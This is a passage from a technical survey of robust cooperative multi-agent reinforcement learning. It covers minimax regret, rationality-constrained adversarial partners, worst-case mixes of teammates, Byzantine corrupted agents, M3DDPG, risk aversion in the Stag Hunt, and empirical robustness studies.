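$$R(\pi,\sigma)=\max_{\pi'}u(\pi',\sigma)-u(\pi,\sigma),$$

and a minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret over the set of partners as small as possible. Nobody can earn anything with a saboteur, so the regret there is 0 whatever the player does. With the other two partners, the regret is $1-p$ and $0.6p$. These are equal at $p=0.625$, where both are 0.375.

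| Player's policy | Return if partner plays A | Return if partner plays B | Return with saboteur | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| A with probability 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.375 |
| A with probability 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 |

The last row shows the maximin policy for a player who knows that the partner won't sabotage. This policy earns the same payoff with either remaining partner. The minimax-regret policy chooses A more often because failing to match on A forgoes a larger payoff.

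Regret removes the influence of partners with whom nothing works, but it can still be dominated by partners who cooperate only under arbitrary conditions. Suppose the set contains 100 partners, each of whom plays A after a different opening signal and sabotages after any other. A player who knew the partner's signal could earn 1. No policy can send every signal with a probability above 0.01, so every policy has a regret of at least 0.99 with one of these partners. A policy then does well on minimax regret mostly by guessing signals evenly. The worst case is still useful only if the set of partners is sensible, and researchers have restricted that set in several ways.

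### Partners who would be rational with someone

If developers reward an attacker for lowering a cooperative partner's return, the attacker can learn to wreck the task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage, meaning that an agent acts against its own interests in the underlying game because its training objective rewards something else. Such an attack reveals nothing about the policy under test. It is also useless for training, because the victim can't learn from a partner with whom every policy fails.

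They require the attacker's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that its partner could have:

$$\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sigma\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some }\pi'.$$

In the example, A is a best response to a partner who plays A, and B is a best response to a partner who plays B. Sabotage is never a best response, because either A or B always earns at least 0.375. With sabotage excluded, the security level rises from 0 to 0.375, and the maximin policy is the one in the last row of the table.

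The constraint makes no difference in two-player zero-sum games, where the most damaging reply is also the attacker's best response. It also leaves the security level of the Stag Hunt at 1/4, because defecting is a best response to a defector. It does not even rule out Ismail's self-destructive "trick", which is the best response to an opponent who also uses it.

Checking directly whether a policy is a best response to something is hard, so Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) adds a helper called a manipulator. The attacker trains only to maximise its own return when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator chooses its play so that the attacker picks up habits that hurt the victim. If $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the attacker and the manipulator, one round of training computes

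$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\phi),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta'\,\nabla_\phi U_{\text{victim}}(\pi,\theta').$$

$U$ is the attacker's own return, and the η's are step sizes. As in LOLA, the manipulator accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. The developers discard the manipulator after training and keep the attacker.

The definition still allows an attacker that sabotages only in situations that never come up with its manipulator, since that attacker is still a best response to the manipulator. RPG makes this less likely by giving a small weight to training the attacker with the victim for the attacker's own reward. If that weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

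In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, the method found a genuine weakness in a policy trained by self-play. In a small kitchen, the policy earned 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an RPG attacker. The policy relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise, but the attacker went counterclockwise, so they blocked each other. Many reasonable partners might also go counterclockwise.

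Lauffer and colleagues also attacked policies in a game where two players collect red or green coins without seeing each other's position. When the players meet, the game draws a coin from each player's collection, and both earn 1 if the colours match. One RPG attack minimised the victim's return. Another maximised the victim's regret, using a third player to estimate what the attacker's partner could have earned.

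| How the victim trained | Return in training | Return under attack on return | Return under attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an RPG attacker | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against an RPG attacker that maximised regret | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

An attacker without the constraint collected no coins and held all three victims to a return of zero. A victim trained against such an attacker also had a return of zero.

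These attacks probably didn't find the worst rational partner. A partner who collects only red coins and one who collects only green are both rational. If the victim can't react to its partner, its average return over the two can't exceed 0.5, so at least one of them must hold it to 0.5 or less. Yet the victim in the last row never scored below 0.84. The attack on return also missed almost all of the self-play policy's weakness.

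Self-sabotage can also mislead developers who want a varied set of training partners. One method rewards policies for scoring well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. In the small kitchen, two such policies earned 240 with their own copies and 1.25 together. They scored badly together because they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish, not because they had learned incompatible styles. With the rationality constraint, they earned 240 both with their own copies and with each other, which suggests that this kitchen leaves little room for different styles.

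Adding the manipulators made this training about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the attackers become rational, although the training pushes them in that direction.

### The worst mix of a set of partners

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything beforehand. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, start with a finite set of training partners and let an imaginary adversary choose how often each one appears. If $\beta(\sigma)$ is the frequency of partner $\sigma$, the policy solves either

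$$\max_\pi\min_\beta\sum_\sigma\beta(\sigma)\,u(\pi,\sigma)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_\pi\max_\beta\sum_\sigma\beta(\sigma)\,R(\pi,\sigma).$$

Training alternates between slightly raising the frequency of partners with whom the policy has a low return or high regret, and slightly improving how the policy plays with the new mix of partners.

In the A-or-B game without a saboteur, the worst mix is a partner who plays A 37.5% of the time. Against this partner, always choosing A and always choosing B both earn 0.375, so a player trained against the fixed mix could settle on always choosing A, which earns nothing when a partner plays B. To prevent this, the partner's frequencies have to keep adjusting to the player's policy during training.

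To make the version based on returns useful, Villin and colleagues assume that no partner gives every policy the same return. This rules out a complete saboteur, but not a nearly useless partner. Suppose the saboteur lets the task succeed one time in a hundred when the player chooses A, so the player's expected return is $0.01p$. The maximin policy now chooses A about 98.4% of the time to raise its return with this partner. Its expected return with a partner who plays B is then only about 0.01, when it could have been 0.6. The minimax-regret policy still chooses A 62.5% of the time.

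Using regret takes more computation because the developer must estimate the best possible return with every partner. In the team's cooking experiments, each estimate took 10 million steps, compared with 40 million to train the policy itself.

Villin and colleagues first tested both versions in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with nine hand-written partners. In each round, both players score 4 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. The policy could also play with a copy of itself, and its score was then the average of the two copies' scores.

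| Training method | Average return | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Best response to all partners equally often | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 |

The maximin policy mostly defects and secures 3 points, the security level. Its regret is 9, the difference between the 12 points that two copies earn each when they always cooperate and the 3 they earn each when they always defect. The minimax-regret policy more than halves the largest regret but gives up 0.74 of the guarantee.

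Part of the maximin policy's regret was avoidable. The worst mix contained only a permanent defector, so the policy never learned what to do when a partner cooperated. A player who defects first and then copies its partner's previous move also guarantees 3 points, but it earns 10 against tit-for-tat, compared with 7 for permanent defection. Villin and colleagues suggest that future methods could search for policies that keep this guarantee but do better with other partners.

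The second test used a cooking game like Overcooked, with ten training partners and ten new partners from the same training process. The partners varied in how much they cared about others' rewards and how strongly they disliked losses. Each soup earned both cooks 20 points.

| Training method | Worst-case return, training partners | Average return, new partners | Worst-case return, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
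|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 225 | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Minimax regret | 144 | 172 | 65 | 248 |
| Best response to all partners equally often | 97 | 151 | 34 | 327 |
| Self-play | 16 | 117 | 7 | 368 |

The two minimax methods did better than the others, but three training runs are too few to tell the two apart on worst-case return or regret with new partners. Their advantage may not come entirely from the criterion. Maximin training also had the highest average return with the training partners, even though training on all partners equally often should maximise that average. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the mix of partners works like a curriculum and speeds up learning. Poor estimates of the best possible returns may have hurt the regret method.

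The maximin policy's worst case fell from 225 to 66 with new partners, so its performance with the training set poorly predicted its performance even with partners from the same process. Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for new partners that resemble the training ones. If each new partner's action probabilities differ from some training partner's by a total of less than ε in every state, the worst-case return falls by less than $\varepsilon T^2 r_{\max}/2$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, ε was 0.5, so the bound allows a fall of 11.25 from a guarantee of 3. This makes it uninformative even for such a short game, although the measured worst case stayed at 3.00.

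### A few corrupted teammates

Both approaches exclude teammates who want to do harm. A designer worried about such teammates can instead assume a limit on how many there are. Suppose three robots can do either one joint job, which is worth 3 but needs all of them, or three separate jobs worth 0.5 each. If one robot may be hostile, the joint job guarantees nothing, while the separate jobs guarantee 1. If all three may be hostile, neither plan guarantees anything.

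Sun and Wang (2026) analyse this threat in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that keeps running but may do anything. In their model, a central controller plans an action for every agent. A fixed group of corrupted agents sees the plan and can replace the actions planned for them. The controller sees the reward and the next state, but not which agents are corrupted or what actions any agent took.

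If the controller knew the corrupted group $B$ and the rules of the game, it could find the best plan by backward induction. With $h$ counting the stages up to $H$ and $V_{H+1}=0$,

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[R+V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,\;a_{-B},\;u\bigr].$$

The controller picks a plan $a$, and the corrupted agents replace their part of it with $u$. This is the same calculation as for a game with alternating turns, so the controller doesn't need to randomise. Sun and Wang also prove that against a policy that depends only on the stage and state, the attackers can't do more damage by remembering earlier play.

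Randomising can be essential when the attackers don't see the plan. Suppose two agents score 1 point if they go through the same one of two doors, and one agent is corrupted. If the corrupted agent sees the plan, it takes the other door and the team scores 0, even if the controller chose the door at random. If it has to choose without seeing the plan, a controller that flips a coin scores 1/2 on average. A controller that always plans the same door still scores 0, because the attacker knows its policy.

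Usually the controller has to learn while the attack is going on. Sun and Wang add up the shortfalls of the policies it uses over $K$ episodes and call the total security regret. If $v$ is the security level, $w(\pi_k)$ the worst-case return of the policy in episode $k$, and $m_k$ its expected return against the attack that actually took place, then

$$v-w(\pi_k)=\bigl(v-m_k\bigr)+\bigl(m_k-w(\pi_k)\bigr).$$

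Sun and Wang's algorithm limits the expected total of the first bracket to the order of $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, ignoring logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions, so the average per episode approaches zero. But the constants are so large that, with ten stages, ten states and four joint actions, the printed bound improves on the trivial one only after more than 80 billion episodes. The algorithm also relies on a planning step that they don't show how to compute efficiently.

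No algorithm can control the second bracket in general. For example, two plans, X and Y, may both earn 1 while the corrupted agent behaves well. In one possible world the agent could reduce X's payoff to 0, and in the other it could reduce Y's to 0. If it behaves well throughout learning, the controller cannot tell the two worlds apart. Any controller will therefore choose the vulnerable plan at least half the time on average in at least one of them, so its security regret there is at least $K/2$. Sun and Wang prove their impossibility result using a pair of games like this.

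If the attack is always within ε of the worst possible one, the second bracketed term is at most ε per episode. This suggests that developers should replace a possibly corrupted teammate with a strong trained exploiter during training, rather than wait to learn of the danger from a real attack.

### Teammates who stray only slightly

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces an older method, M3DDPG, which trains each agent as if all the others were acting against it but limits how far each teammate departs from its usual behaviour. It builds on MADDPG, in which each agent $i$ learns an estimate $Q_i$ of its return based on the actions of all agents.

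M3DDPG replaces the other agents' actions with ones that lower $Q_i$, much as Littman's minimax-Q takes the opponent's most damaging action. But actions in these games are continuous, such as the force on a moving body, so the method can't compare every option. It takes a single step in the most damaging direction:

$$a_j\leftarrow a_j-\alpha_j\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_{a_j}Q_i.$$

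The step size $\alpha_j$ controls how hostile agent $j$ can be. With $\alpha_j=0$ for every other agent, the method reduces to MADDPG. Li and colleagues found that small hostile steps by teammates and larger ones by opponents could improve the learned policies. A teammate who deviates slightly usually makes the task harder but not impossible, so the agent still has something to learn.

Li and colleagues ran tests in four games in which a team faces one opponent, such as several slow predators chasing faster prey. They froze each team and trained a new opponent solely to lower its return. Teams trained with M3DDPG earned higher returns than those trained with MADDPG in all four games. No teammate was hostile in these tests, so they don't show whether the small steps protect a team against sabotage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single step finds only a locally worst action, so an opponent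 with a very different strategy may still beat the trained team.

### When caution makes cooperation less stable

A developer might also handle unreliable partners by penalising risk. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, argue that this makes cooperation harder to maintain. They study a version of the Stag Hunt in which hunting hare gives the same payoff whatever the partner does. For example, hunting hare might give 0.5, while hunting stag gives 1 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, stag has the higher average payoff when $q$ is above 0.5.

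Their risk-averse player subtracts a multiple β of the standard deviation from the expected return, which is an approximation to a measure called entropic value-at-risk. Stag is then better only if

$$q-\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;>\;0.5.$$

With β = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.72. If the partner cooperates 60% of the time, an ordinary player hunts stag, but the risk-averse player hunts hare. An extremely risk-averse player follows the maximin policy, which is to always hunt hare.

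The threshold matters because learning partners keep experimenting. A few accidental defections can make a player cooperate less, which gives its partner less reason to cooperate. Ganguly and colleagues say that cooperation collapses for good once it falls below the threshold. In their formula, cooperation declines toward the threshold but never crosses it, so a chance fluctuation must cause the final collapse.

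They propose to penalise uncertainty in the learning steps instead of the returns. Their algorithm, RATTL, keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often the partner cooperates and multiplies each learning step by

$$\tau=\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

With β = 4, the steps shrink by half when the partner cooperates half the time, but only by about 16% when it cooperates 95% or 5% of the time. The player therefore reacts slowly to an erratic partner but can still learn quickly that a partner has started to defect consistently.

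Ganguly and colleagues claim to prove that this lowers the threshold for cooperation. But τ is positive, so it changes the size of a step but not its direction, and it doesn't make hunting stag more profitable at any given $q$. Its benefit must come from a weaker reaction to noise. They report nearly 100% cooperation under severe partner noise that makes ordinary learners defect, although the method fails when the partner's behaviour changes too drastically. RATTL is designed to preserve cooperation with a noisy partner, not to limit the harm a hostile one can do.

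### Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to others?

It generally does not, according to a much larger set of experiments. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and voltage control in power grids. The researchers trained teams with three common algorithms under ideal conditions, then tested them under 13 kinds of disturbance.

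| What changed | Disturbances | Which agents |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, step-by-step attacks, attacks learned over many steps | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly |
| Actions | Random actions, step-by-step attacks, attacks learned over many steps | All agents slightly, or one agent more strongly |
| Environment | Properties such as mass or speed, with the worst of 50 samples as the score | Whole team |

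The attacks on actions mixed a harmful policy with the agent's normal one. The stronger attack gave the harmful policy a weight of only 0.2, so the attacked agent was much less dangerous than a fully corrupted teammate.

Teams that cooperated better in ideal conditions also tended to cope better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Robustness to one type of disturbance didn't reliably extend to another, and robustness to disturbances of the whole team didn't reliably extend to disturbances of one agent. For example, a team that tolerated noise in everyone's actions could fail when one agent's observations were wrong. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while the other two algorithms coped better with disturbed observations.

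Training settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. The common practice of sharing one network among all agents could make teams less robust. Stopping training early consistently helped. Combining the best settings improved performance by an average of 53% without disturbances and 35% with them.

Li and colleagues define robustness as the average return over 13 disturbances, so a policy could score well and still fail completely under one of them. This is a practical concern because they found that robustness doesn't carry over from one kind of disturbance to another, so a developer can't treat success against one kind as evidence of success against the rest.

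Teams can also fail without any disturbance. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for cases where each agent follows its own estimates but the agents' choices don't fit together. Agents with a shared reward should roughly agree on how much the team can earn from a given starting position. If one expects 100 and another expects 20, at least one of them is wrong. The method runs tests only from starting positions where the agents disagree widely. In most of the configurations tried, it exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic search, although it can miss disagreements that arise later in play.
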